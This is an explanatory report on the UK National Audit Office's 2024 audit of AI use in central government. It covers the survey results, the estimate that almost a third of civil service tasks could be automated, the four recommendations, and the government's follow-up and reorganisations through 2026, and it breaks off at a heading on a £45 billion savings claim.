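# The UK National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI in government: its recommendations and the productivity claims it examined

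## What the auditors examined and what they found

*Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) examines how well the UK's central government had prepared to use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. The National Audit Office (NAO), the independent body that audits central government spending for Parliament, published the report on 15 March 2024. In the 2023 Autumn Statement, the government had valued the possible productivity benefits of AI in the public sector at billions of pounds, and a Cabinet Office unit had estimated that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks. The auditors found few working systems, many pilots and plans, and a draft strategy for spreading AI through the public sector that had no owner, budget or measures of success.

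### The National Audit Office and its powers

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, is an officer of the House of Commons and independent of ministers and the civil service. Gareth Davies held the post in 2024. The office audits departments' accounts and publishes around 60 value for money reports a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Who we are*. In each, it assesses whether public bodies have made the best use of their resources to achieve the results they intended. Section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* allows the Comptroller to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" of spending, but not to question the merits of the policy behind it. The auditors could therefore examine whether government had a workable plan for using AI in public services, but not whether it was right to want AI there.

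The office also cannot compel anyone to act. Audited bodies may comment on a report's accuracy and presentation before publication, though the Comptroller decides the final wording. Afterwards they tell the auditors whether they accept each recommendation and what they have done about it. According to the National Audit Office's *Request for information about NAO Recommendations Tracker* (2024), a reply to a student's freedom of information request, the auditors ask for evidence of progress but do not tell a department how to carry out a recommendation, since they might later have to audit the result. Parliament applies stronger pressure. As the office explained in *What is a value for money study?* (2016), most of its reports go to the Public Accounts Committee (PAC), a House of Commons committee that questions senior officials on them and then makes its own recommendations. The government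 must reply to those.

Because AI was at such an early stage, the auditors examined the government's preparations for the 2024 report rather than the value of money already spent. They concluded that value for money was at risk if the government did not settle which department was in charge.

### Who was responsible for AI in early 2024

The Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shared responsibility for AI in government. Within the Cabinet Office, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) set the direction and technical standards for digital work across government and was responsible for getting public bodies to adopt AI, while the Government Digital Service (GDS) built shared products and platforms such as GOV.UK. DSIT led AI policy for the whole economy. It also contributed to the public sector's own use of AI through its guidance on trustworthy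 systems and its work on public sector innovation.

The newest body was the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a Cabinet Office team that builds AI tools for departments. The government announced it in November 2023, and it began with 30 technical experts, according to *Welcome to the i.AI* by its head of strategy, Vickie Bew (2024). Two weeks before the auditors reported, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden announced in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good* that the team would grow to 70. He added that he had agreed with the Treasury that government AI projects would be funded only if departments worked with i.AI, and that every department now had a minister responsible for AI. The incubator estimated that it would need £101 million over the five years to 2028-29, before inflation.

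Two units in the same department thus had some control over other departments' AI spending, i.AI through Dowden's new condition and CDDO through its existing controls on digital and technology projects. The National Audit Office saw potential for "confusion and overlap" in the wider arrangement. In January 2025, the government merged CDDO, i.AI and GDS into a new Government Digital Service within DSIT, according to the UK government's *Central Digital and Data Office* page.

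By 2024 the UK government had been encouraging the use of AI in public services for six years. In the *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, ministers and industry promised to stimulate the uptake of AI, "including within the public sector", and created a £20 million fund for technology firms to develop solutions for public services. Between November 2018 and April 2019, GDS and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, reviewed where AI could have the most effect in the public sector. The review led them to publish *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, and ministers listed fraud detection and the sorting of enquiries among the promising uses in the *Government Technology Innovation Strategy* (2019). The review also identified seven projects. CDDO told the auditors that no specific action or additional funding followed for any of them,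 although individual departments may have taken them forward. The *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 included the aim that the public sector should set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI, but the auditors found no clear accountabilities, implementation plan or performance measures for that aim. The group overseeing delivery no longer existed by March 2022, and DSIT did not set up a new board until October 2023. Also in 2023, CDDO, DSIT and the Treasury began work on a separate strategy for AI adoption in the public sector, which was still a draft when the auditors read it.

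### The evidence and its limits

The main evidence was a survey that the National Audit Office sent in autumn 2023 to 89 bodies: 17 ministerial departments, all 20 non-ministerial departments and 52 arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers). Eighty-seven replied. The 52 arm's-length bodies accounted for about 98% of the operating expenditure of all such bodies, but the survey left out most of the smaller ones. Most answers arrived in October, before the government announced i.AI and before CDDO issued its guidance on generative AI in January 2024.

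The auditors also held 42 interviews. Fourteen were with CDDO, DSIT and i.AI, eight with other government bodies and five with outside technology specialists. The other 15 were for four case studies of the Department for Work and Pensions, the Ministry of Justice, Natural England and the NHS AI Lab. The auditors chose bodies that already had experience of AI or of supporting it. They wanted illustrations rather than a representative sample, and did not audit any individual AI system.

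Each body surveyed chose its own respondent, though the auditors suggested that the chief digital and information officer might be suitable. The auditors did not check the answers, which matters most for the count of AI systems in use. Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, 15 kept no register of their live systems, so their respondents had no sure way of counting them.

The auditors also counted only systems that learn from data. They left out simple rules-based automation, civil servants' own use of public chatbots, and features that come with ordinary software, such as spam filters. The survey did not cover the National Health Service, local councils or schools, although the draft strategy was meant for the whole public sector. The results therefore describe only the AI that central government bodies had knowingly adopted, which is less than their staff were using.

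### How far government had got

The headline results have different bases, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Survey result, autumn 2023 | Share | Number of bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Had deployed at least one AI system | 37% | 32 of 87 |
| Were piloting or planning AI | 70% | 61 of 87 |
| Had an AI strategy | 21% | 18 of 87 |
| Had assurance processes that covered AI risks | 30% | 26 of 87 |
| Always or usually met the algorithmic transparency standard | 25% | 8 of the 32 with deployed AI |

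The 32 bodies with deployed AI reported 74 uses between them, typically one or two each. Of these bodies, 29 were also among the 61 that were piloting or planning AI. The other 32 of the 61 had only pilots or plans, and 23 bodies had no deployed AI, pilots or plans. The median body with pilots or plans was exploring four uses, and 82% of this group expected to deploy the first of these uses within 12 months. Between 35 and 45 of the 87 bodies were piloting or planning generative AI, which produces new text, images or code.

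Most of the AI already in use was modest and specialised. HM Land Registry had a tool that compares application forms with other registration documents and marks the differences for a caseworker. Natural England used satellite images and field records to predict habitats across England without surveying the whole country. HM Revenue & Customs had a digital assistant, not based on generative AI, that passes customers to a human adviser when it cannot help. Only six of the 32 bodies used AI to deal directly with the public or provide a service to them, while 21 used it to support operational decisions, such as which cases to examine first.

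The survey provides little evidence on whether the AI systems saved money. The auditors asked bodies which effects they *expected* from their AI, and 28 of the 32 expected better services, 22 more efficient ones and 20 quicker ones. Only five expected a substantial redesign of a service. These expectations came from the organisations that had bought or built the systems, and the auditors did not measure results against them.

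Controls on AI had not kept up with its use. Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, only seven had an AI strategy and 15 had risk and quality assurance processes that took account of AI. Twenty-four always or usually gave each system a named owner, but only 15 always or usually identified AI systems at organisation level before they went live. Of the 87 bodies, a further 61% planned to write a strategy and a further 46% planned assurance processes.

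The weakest result was for compliance with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government standard for publishing information about public bodies' algorithmic tools. Twelve of the 32 bodies never complied with it. The standard may not have applied in some of these cases, since it covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them, and many of the 74 uses were internal. It was also voluntary at the time of the survey. DSIT announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory for all departments.

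### What stood in the way

The auditors gave all 87 bodies a list of possible barriers and asked whether they agreed with each. Seventy per cent agreed that they had difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills, and the same share said they lacked funding. Uncertainty over legal liability came next at 67%, followed by a lack of available or good-quality data at 62% and the risk of inaccurate or unreliable outputs at 57%. Only 23% cited a lack of clear opportunities, and 15% a lack of demand from senior leaders.

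The skills shortage predated the interest in generative AI. The National Audit Office had earlier counted about 4,100 digital, data and technology vacancies in government in October 2022 and found that public sector pay did not attract the people needed. By autumn 2023, contractors, agency workers and temporary staff made up roughly a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals, a dependence that government had promised to reduce. The incubator could offer higher pay case by case, but its team of 70 was small compared with the shortage.

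The auditors were more worried about old technology than the bodies they surveyed. Only 40% of bodies agreed that their digital infrastructure was insufficient for AI, and 47% disagreed. The auditors treated legacy systems (old IT that is risky or costly to run) as a fundamental obstacle, based on their earlier reports and what the case study bodies told them. Their view seems the safer one for large-scale AI, because a tool that handles every case in a department has to connect to old databases that a pilot can often work around. CDDO expected to have agreed plans for the riskiest systems by 2025, though the repairs would take longer.

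### The draft strategy and its gaps

The draft strategy for AI adoption in the public sector had four aims: world-leading safe and transparent use of AI, better services that the public trusts, civil servants with the right tools and skills, and more productive public organisations. Under the draft, central government departments were to have AI adoption plans that had been costed and reviewed by June 2024, all civil servants were to receive basic AI training by the end of 2024, and 90% of senior civil servants were to improve their skills in using AI by April 2025.

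The draft strategy lacked the arrangements needed to deliver its aims. CDDO, DSIT and i.AI were to lead the work jointly, but the draft did not make any one department accountable for the outcome. It included no account of where money and staff would come from. Performance measures were still to be decided, and there was no baseline for judging progress. The National Audit Office had criticised the 2021 strategy for several of the same omissions, so the draft's early stage is less likely to be the only reason for them.

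Oversight was also incomplete. CDDO planned to run the programme through existing digital and data boards, which did not represent schools, the police or the wider health sector. DSIT's boards for national AI policy were largely separate from these. CDDO accepted that closer links would be useful, and in March 2024 the government was reviewing the arrangements.

When the National Audit Office released the report, Davies warned that government "will not secure the benefits it has identified" without prompt action on the barriers. The auditors expected large gains to require significant changes to how departments work and to civil servants' jobs, but the draft strategy did not yet cover in detail what staff and skills government would need after those changes.

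## The estimate that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated

The estimate comes from an analysis that CDDO carried out in autumn 2023, and most of what is public about it is in two short paragraphs of the NAO's report. Ministers made a very similar claim in HM Treasury's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023), published on 22 November, which valued the "potential productivity benefits from applying AI to routine tasks" across the public sector in the billions. The Treasury did not say how many billions, over what period, or who had made this estimate. It gave no footnote for the claim, though it did for others in the same passage, including that police reforms could save up to 38 million officer hours a year and that capping the size of the civil service could save up to £1 billion by March 2025.

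CDDO's analysis is probably the source. It dates from the same season, concerns routine tasks and also gives a figure in the "billions", but neither the Treasury nor the auditors explicitly made the connection.

Chancellor Jeremy Hunt presented AI that day as part of a wider effort to cut paperwork. He complained that public servants wasted a day every week on administration, and said that new technology and less paperwork could save millions of working hours a week, including 750,000 in the police (Horton, 2023, *Chancellor wants to see AI and other tech improve public sector productivity*). The police figure came from a separate review of policing, which proposed cutting bureaucracy as well as buying technology, so it does not measure what AI could save.

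### How CDDO reached the figure

CDDO identified which types of task civil servants spend their time on are routine, then calculated the efficiency gain if AI did them instead. According to the National Audit Office, this led to the estimate that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated, along with potential gains worth billions.

CDDO treated a task as automatable if it was routine, so its estimate reflects how much civil service work is routine more than what any AI system can do. Some routine tasks are hard to automate, such as checking a claim against a standard list when the evidence is a badly scanned letter. The definition may also have left out work that AI can do, such as summarising an unfamiliar report, in which case the true share would be higher than a third.

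The auditors' account is too brief for the number to be checked. It contains no list of tasks, no source for the data on civil servants' time and no value for an hour of that time. It is also unclear whether "almost a third" refers to tasks or to hours, which matters because a third of tasks might take up a fifth of the working week or half of it. The estimate also covers only the civil service, while the Treasury's figure, in the billions, covered the whole public sector, where nurses, teachers and police officers do a different mix of work.

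Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), a team with a contact at DSIT, have since tried a more open method, which other researchers can examine and dispute. They took job adverts for 193,497 civil service vacancies over six years and used a large language model to score 1,542,411 tasks, about eight per vacancy, for their exposure to AI. They then calculated the average score for each role and how much the scores varied within it. This does not settle whether CDDO was right, because AI may help with an exposed task without replacing the person who does it, and a job advert rarely shows how long each task takes.

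### What was missing

CDDO did not assess whether government could achieve the gains or what they would cost. Achieving them would depend on whether the available tools were accurate enough and worked with departments' existing systems, and whether managers could reorganise jobs around them. The costs would include software, data preparation, training and human checking. Because the estimate does not subtract these costs, the "billions" are a gross figure, and the net gain could be much smaller or even negative. CDDO accepted that the estimate needed further scrutiny and evidence, and that the gains would require substantial investment.

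The NAO reported the estimate without endorsing or recalculating it. Its staff discussed the analysis of AI opportunities in interviews and reviewed documents about it, but the methods they describe do not include testing the figures. They should have worded the report more carefully. In the summary, the NAO says that CDDO "identified" that AI could automate almost a third of tasks, and in the conclusion it says that the centre of government "has identified the potential for large-scale productivity gains". The NAO also notes in the summary that work on feasibility and cost was missing, but a hurried reader could mistake the gains for an audit finding.

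Some economists doubted that gains would come quickly. In City AM's *Can AI help solve the UK's public sector productivity puzzle?*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, pointed out that the benefits of electricity took 50 years to appear in productivity statistics. The economist Bart van Ark thought that gains would be harder to achieve in the public sector than in the private sector, and that they would not come without a longer-term strategy.

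### From tasks to posts: an illustration

The illustrative figures below, which do not come from CDDO or the NAO, show how much the missing work matters. They start with 100 staff who spend a third of their time on routine tasks.

| Step | Calculation | Posts' worth of time | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 100 × 1/3 | about 33 | Routine tasks fill a third of working hours |
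| Automated in practice | 33 × 1/2 | about 17 | AI can take over half of that work, after allowing for checks and corrections |
| Put to use | 17 × 1/2 | about 8 | Managers can turn half of the freed time into other useful work or fewer posts |

About eight posts' worth of time remain from the original 33, before any costs. This result depends heavily on the two 50% shares. If both were 80%, about 21 posts' worth would remain, and if both were 25%, only about two. CDDO's analysis, as the auditors described it, covers the first row. Feasibility work would have supplied evidence for the other two rows.

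Seventeen posts' worth of time, spread evenly over 100 people, is about 74 minutes each in a 7.4-hour working day, and much of it may come in short gaps between other tasks. A department therefore cannot remove 17 posts without redistributing the remaining work. Even the eight posts' worth may not be a cashable saving, meaning one that lets a department spend less. If staff use the time to clear a backlog, the public gets a faster service but the pay bill stays the same. If the tools and training cost as much each year as two salaries, the gain falls to the equivalent of six posts.

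### The Spring Budget of March 2024

The government set out larger productivity claims on 6 March 2024, nine days before the NAO reported. Hunt (2024), in *Spring Budget 2024 speech*, cited the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, as saying that a 5% rise in public sector productivity would be equivalent to about £20 billion in extra funding. He said the government's plans could deliver "that – and more". The £20 billion is the 5% rise expressed in pounds, not a forecast of what AI would achieve. Hunt also said public sector productivity was nearly 6% below its pre-pandemic level, so a 5% rise would not quite have restored it.

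Hunt also promised a plan to achieve "tens of billions" in savings recommended by Davies, the head of the NAO. That sum did not come from CDDO's estimate. HM Treasury's *Seizing the Opportunity* (2024) explains that Davies had named five areas for savings in January 2024: procurement, fraud and tax evasion, major projects, asset management and digital transformation. AI might help in several of them.

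The actual funding was much smaller. In HM Treasury's *Spring Budget 2024* (2024), the government committed £800 million to productivity projects outside the NHS and expected up to £1.8 billion of benefits over the forecast period. The package included special schools, children's homes and violence prevention, so the £1.8 billion is not an estimate of what AI would save. The AI projects in it included:

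- the expansion of i.AI that Dowden had announced;
- £34 million for AI to detect fraud, which the Treasury expected to save £100 million; and
- pilots to help planning authorities produce local plans in 30 months instead of an average of seven years.

The fraud project had both a cost and an expected saving, but CDDO had not produced both figures for routine tasks. The Treasury gave no separate value for automating routine tasks in this package. The Cabinet Office was still working with departments on their AI adoption plans, which were to be ready for a Spending Review after the general election.

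Hunt said the gains would allow tighter public spending without cuts to services only if they were "cash-releasing". Civil Service World (2024) reported that he had also used a newspaper interview before the Budget to repeat his aim of cutting civil service jobs. The previous autumn, the Treasury had said it would ask departments for plans to return the civil service to its pre-pandemic size, after growth of around 66,000 since 2019. Meeting Hunt's condition therefore depended on the last row of the table, where freed time becomes a smaller pay bill, and CDDO had not tested whether departments could achieve that.

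### How the press and politicians responded

In its press release of 15 March, the NAO gave the potential savings more prominence than the doubts about them. It began by saying that AI could transform public services, "potentially delivering billions of pounds in productivity savings", and attributed this to its own report, although the estimate was the government's. The NAO warned that wide-scale benefits would require changes to working practices and old IT, but it did not mention the estimate that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated, or that CDDO had not examined feasibility or cost.

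*Whitehall lacks the skills to implement AI, says National Audit Office*, a story by McKeon (2024) for the Press Association news agency, attributed to the NAO the claim that AI could save taxpayers billions. McKeon wrote that the government "lacks a coherent plan" to adopt AI. The NAO had used similar words about the 2021 National AI Strategy, not about the newer draft. But McKeon also reported that the government had yet to examine the cost of the gains or whether they were feasible, so the story was more informative on this point than the NAO's press release.

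McKeon also wrote, wrongly, that "70% of Whitehall departments" were exploring opportunities to use AI. The 70% was a share of all the public bodies that replied to the survey, most of which were arm's-length bodies, and the auditors published no separate figure for departments. LBC (2024) repeated the error when it ran the agency's copy under the same headline. Computer Weekly's *Government needs 'realistic plan' for adopting AI, says NAO* (2024) covered the effects on civil servants' jobs in more detail, but gave the number of bodies surveyed as 80 and did not mention that work on feasibility and cost was missing.

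In a statement that McKeon quoted, Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who then chaired the PAC, called on the Cabinet Office to share what departments had already learned about AI. She also said the government must be clear about who was responsible for the adoption strategy and "how it will be delivered and funded". She did not dispute the predicted benefits. A government spokesperson replied that AI could "revolutionise public services and boost productivity", and cited £3.5 billion of investment in the technology over ten years and the expansion of i.AI, but did not address whether the savings were feasible or what they would cost.

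### The request for CDDO's evidence

On 11 July 2024, a requester used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NAO for the survey and for CDDO's correspondence about the estimate. The NAO refused on 9 August. Its reply, *NAO report on AI use in government* (2024), relies on section 33 of the Act, which exempts information held by public auditors if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice their audit work.

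The NAO argued that it depends on other bodies to provide information promptly and frankly. If it released sensitive material beyond what its reports required, those bodies might become less willing to help. Auditors would then have to use their legal powers of access more often, making audits slower and more expensive. Government bodies had also completed the survey in confidence, on the understanding that the NAO would publish only combined results. The NAO accepted that transparency about the use of public money was in the public interest, but decided that effective auditing mattered more in this case. The requester could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Information Commissioner.

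These reasons are stronger for the survey than for CDDO's correspondence. The survey's respondents were promised confidentiality, but the NAO cited no comparable promise for withholding CDDO's material. It relied instead on the general need for frank exchanges with the bodies it audits. That is a reasonable concern for an auditor, but the refusal meant outsiders could not see from this correspondence how CDDO had defined a routine task or valued the time saved.

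CDDO could still have published the analysis. Section 33 applies only to public authorities with audit functions, so CDDO could not have used it to refuse a similar request, although other exemptions might have applied. When DSIT later estimated the share of routine work in each civil service grade, its method was not public either, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

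## What the report recommended and what government did

The National Audit Office made four recommendations in March 2024. In the first, it asked the Cabinet Office to do the work that CDDO had left out of its estimate. The Cabinet Office was to draw up a single feasible plan for AI in the public sector, building on departments' own adoption plans and identifying uses that several departments could share. It was then to assess whether the plan could deliver the large productivity gains that the Cabinet Office had identified. The auditors did not ask for a separate cost estimate, perhaps because departments already had to cost their own plans.

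Under the accountability part of the same recommendation, the Cabinet Office was to publish performance measures that matched the strategy's aims, since the draft had none. It was also to work with DSIT to check that the strategy and its oversight arrangements were fit for purpose, and to review them within a year of their introduction.

The other three recommendations dealt with practical barriers. In the auditors' survey, 74% of bodies said help with sharing knowledge was very important, more than for any other kind of support. The auditors therefore asked the Cabinet Office to find a way to gather lessons from across government and use them to choose and test AI tools that could be scaled up. They asked CDDO to keep prioritising legacy systems and data under its 2022–2025 digital roadmap, and to make sure later plans did the same.

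The NAO also recommended that CDDO review the government's guidance, standards and checks on AI, because some bodies had struggled to navigate them. The review should cover controls on digital spending, independent technical checks on AI that departments buy, guidance on quality assurance, and alignment with international standards. It should also consider whether departments needed more pressure to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

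The report addressed every recommendation to the Cabinet Office or to CDDO, and gave DSIT a supporting role. It did not explicitly recommend putting one department in charge, even though it warned that leaving this open put value for money at risk. The NAO may have held back because the prime minister decides how to divide work between departments.

Departments' AI adoption plans were due in June 2024, during a general election campaign. Neither the Public Accounts Committee's later report nor the government's replies to it mention whether departments finished the plans.

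### One department for digital government

On 8 July 2024, days after taking office, the new Labour government announced that CDDO, GDS and i.AI would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). This gave DSIT the lead on both AI policy and AI adoption.

In January 2025, DSIT published *A blueprint for modern digital government*, its plan to reform digital services across the public sector. Every public sector organisation would have to put a digital leader on its executive committee and a digital non-executive director on its board by 2026. DSIT also promised to find money for legacy systems, create a national data library to make public data easier to find and reuse, and write a framework for buying AI. Departments would have to publish figures on their results, including value for money and AI adoption, at least once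 a year.

Cabinet Office officials told the PAC that the move had largely dealt with the auditors' concerns about accountability and complexity, but the committee thought it was too early to tell.

### The Public Accounts Committee's findings

The PAC reported on 26 March 2025, a year after the auditors, that old technology and poor data were still putting the use of AI at risk. DSIT estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024. CDDO had promised repair plans for the 72 systems with the highest risk, but 21 of those systems still had no repair funding. Officials told the committee that departments had too often moved repair money to other things. They also said that departments needed to change their culture and consider the public's collective interest when weighing the risks of sharing data.

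The shortage of skilled staff had not eased either. About half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and technical architects earned about £30,000 a year less than in the private sector. Digital and data staff made up 5.4% of the civil service, compared with 8% to 12% in private companies. The PAC had raised the problem in earlier reports and doubted that DSIT's reforms would succeed where previous attempts had failed.

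The committee also criticised slow progress on transparency. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records under the transparency standard, almost a year after DSIT announced that the standard would become mandatory for departments. DSIT still had no systematic way of collecting lessons from AI pilots, and the committee saw few examples of successful large-scale use. Suppliers, charities and academics told the committee that a few large technology companies dominated the AI market and slow government purchasing could leave departments tied to one supplier.

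The PAC welcomed DSIT's new role but was "seriously concerned" about whether the department had enough influence over others. It asked DSIT to support its forthcoming digital roadmap with clear responsibilities, delivery dates and measures of progress and spending. It also asked the Cabinet Office to consider placing a senior GDS officer in every department.

The committee did not repeat the auditors' request to assess whether the government's plan could deliver the predicted gains, so the government could respond to all of its recommendations without saying whether the gains were achievable. The committee returned to savings in an exchange with DSIT in March 2026, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from Permanent Secretary* (2026).

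### The government's response

The government replied in June 2025 with a Treasury minute, its formal response to a Public Accounts Committee report. By December, it agreed with all 13 parts of the committee's recommendations and counted four as implemented, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025). Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, revised several dates in a letter of 18 May 2026, which the committee published as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The dates in the last column come from Beyond the Vote's online summary of that letter, also titled *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

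| What the PAC asked for | Status or target in December 2025 | Update in May 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fund repairs to the highest-risk legacy systems | Implemented | – |
| Measure the cost of legacy systems and of failing to fix them | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track repair money and act on slow progress | May 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Address poor data and barriers to sharing it | Implemented | – |
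| Report on compliance with the transparency standard | January 2026 | – |
| Explain spending controls for high-risk AI | Implemented | – |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Completed 11 May |
| Collect and share lessons from pilots | May 2026 | – |
| Say how it will identify and expand useful AI products | May 2026 | – |
| Explain the framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
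| Give the digital roadmap a clear implementation plan | Implemented | – |
| Consider reporting on digital progress in annual accounts, and put digital leaders on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Consider placing GDS officers in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 |

The two legacy targets in the second column had already slipped from January 2026. Mian blamed the further delay in measuring costs on the time DSIT needed to find enough staff and money for the work. He said the department was still committed to delivering the recommendations in full.

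The government's use of "implemented" often overstated its progress. It counted the recommendation on data as implemented because it planned to describe the work in a roadmap it had not yet published. It also counted the recommendation on explaining spending controls as implemented while the related AI Risk Management Framework was still "due for publication shortly", although the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office were already using the framework.

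The list of completed work also included the roadmap's implementation plan, a month before the roadmap appeared. The Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) describes the roadmap as an action plan for the whole public sector, covering projects up to 2030. In a statement of 19 January 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), ministers promised annual updates on milestones and results. But in the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for January to March, the government was still choosing its measures and promised a first set in the next update. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a separate Commons committee, criticised the lack of overarching measures.

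The planned measures would not fill the gap the auditors had found. In *How we'll track progress*, the UK government says it will start by tracking the digital efficiencies central departments have identified. A department can identify an efficiency long before it saves any money, so this tracking alone would not show whether AI had delivered the predicted gains.

### Progress on legacy systems, pilots and purchasing

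After the 2025 Spending Review, GDS and the Treasury ring-fenced money for important legacy and cyber security programmes and began monitoring departments so that they could step in if the money went elsewhere, as PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported. This addressed one of the PAC's complaints. But DSIT told the PAC in another letter on 21 May 2026 that it could not use its 2024 data to produce a prioritised list of legacy systems across government. The data were incomplete and out of date, and the systems' severity scores did not closely match how inefficient they were, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The government may therefore have been able to direct money to dangerous systems without knowing which repairs would save the most.

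Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that DSIT had closed some internal AI pilots that spring, redirected work on ethics guidance and paused its digital sourcing strategy to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which the department called "our most urgent task". This followed the auditors' advice to prioritise legacy systems. But pausing the sourcing strategy made the PAC's recommendation on purchasing harder to meet, because the committee wanted the framework for buying AI to fit that strategy. The government also dropped its plan to publish guidance on buying AI responsibly, and chose to put advice on its AI Knowledge Hub website instead.

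On competition, Mian pointed to an existing government purchasing system that gave departments access to 598 AI suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. These figures cover firms that can compete for work, but don't show how much of the money goes to small ones. The committee's main worry was the dominance of large firms.

The government made more progress on sharing lessons. DSIT published guides and case studies on the Knowledge Hub and collected evidence from pilots that it called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. On 11 June 2026, the Government Digital Service published what it had learned from the pilots, according to its *Modern digital government* blog. In February, the Treasury had set up a panel including IBM, the AI company Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute to advise on extending existing AI uses across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury calls in private sector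 to help departments scale up AI use*).

In December 2025, DSIT was still developing a proposal for technical components that departments could share to expand successful pilots, and had not yet secured funding. Its transparency work was further ahead, with more than 90 records published by then. DSIT expected to have records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools it had identified in departments, but that target excluded arm's-length bodies.

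### The target for digital staff

After Mian's May letter on skills, the PAC's chair wrote to him again in mid-June, and Mian (2026) replied on 14 July with more detail. The government wanted digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, compared with about 5% in 2026. To reach that, GDS planned a workforce strategy, reforms to specialist pay, apprenticeships, free technical training and a scheme for people returning to work after a long break. The government had reported the launch of the returners' scheme in March, but Mian now described it as a pilot due by the fourth quarter of 2026-27.

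The target is an imperfect measure of AI skills because many digital and cyber specialists do not work on AI, and their share would rise if the rest of the civil service shrank, even if the government hired nobody. Mian told the committee that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". Without these, the government could not say whether 10% would be enough to carry out its AI plans. He said other indicators would include recruitment, retention and the use of contractors, and promised to publish more detailed performance figures once the data were good enough.

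### The abolition of DSIT

Eight days after Mian's letter, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, divided its work between three parts of government, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*:

- the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI;
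- the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over GDS; and
- the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science and innovation.

The government also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, arguing that AI adoption was urgent enough for the centre of government to lead. It also argued that technology and innovation were the basis of all industry and public services rather than separate sectors, so it wanted DSIT's functions in the departments where they could have the most direct effect.

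In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake. She accepted that DSIT had at first struggled to influence other departments, but argued that it had just got through the disruption of its own reorganisation. She said breaking it up could be expensive and would make coordination harder. She added that moving AI to the centre might not speed up its adoption, because GDS had struggled to transform digital services when it was in the Cabinet Office. In *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations*, Phillips (2026) warned that separating AI policy from digital and data policy could make decisions harder.

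These objections are persuasive because the new arrangement separates responsibility for AI adoption from many of the people who would carry it out. According to Dunlop, i.AI is now part of GDS, which would put it in DCMS, although the government's announcement does not name i.AI. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) shows that the government's Chief AI Officer is also in DCMS. The Cabinet Office now leads on both policy and adoption, but unlike in 2024, much of the technical expertise is elsewhere.

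When the Science and Technology Committee examined the changes, three senior ministers explained them in a joint letter, listed in the committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). On 22 October, the committee said the government had not explained how it would establish clear leadership of digital transformation or responded to the committee's call for a chief digital officer at permanent secretary level. The government said its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital spending across departments and public bodies, according to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without those figures, it would be difficult to compare any gains from AI with their cost.

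In the same response, the government made new commitments to develop a strategy for reducing its dependence on particular suppliers and to publish an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a taskforce on legacy systems.

The National Audit Office's *Recommendations tracker* lists the office's recommendations since April 2019. The statuses below come instead from the government's replies to Parliament and its progress reports, which do not always match the office's recommendations exactly.

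| NAO recommendation | Main action taken | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A feasible plan assessed against the predicted gains, with published measures and a governance review | Blueprint in January 2025 and roadmap in January 2026; two reorganisations | Government's replies to the PAC contain no assessment against the gains; measures still in development in July 2026; leadership disputed in October 2026 |
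| (b) Shared lessons from pilots and AI uses that can expand | AI Knowledge Hub, AI Exemplars and Treasury panel | Lessons published in June 2026; plan for expanding pilots still needed funding in December 2025 |
| (c) Continued priority for legacy systems and data | Ring-fenced repair money; over £100 million for the National Data Library | Cost measurement and tracking of repair money due in autumn 2026; taskforce action plan due by the end of 2026 |
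| (d) Review of guidance, spending controls, assurance and the transparency standard | Extra questions about high-risk AI in spending checks; more than 90 transparency records | AI buying framework due in September 2026; separate guidance on responsible AI purchasing dropped |

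## Larger savings claims and the evidence from trials

In January 2025, the Labour government's *State of digital government review* claimed that digitisation could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, far more than CDDO's unspecified "billions" and equal to 4–7% of public sector spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called this a "£45bn jackpot".

### How the government reached £45 billion

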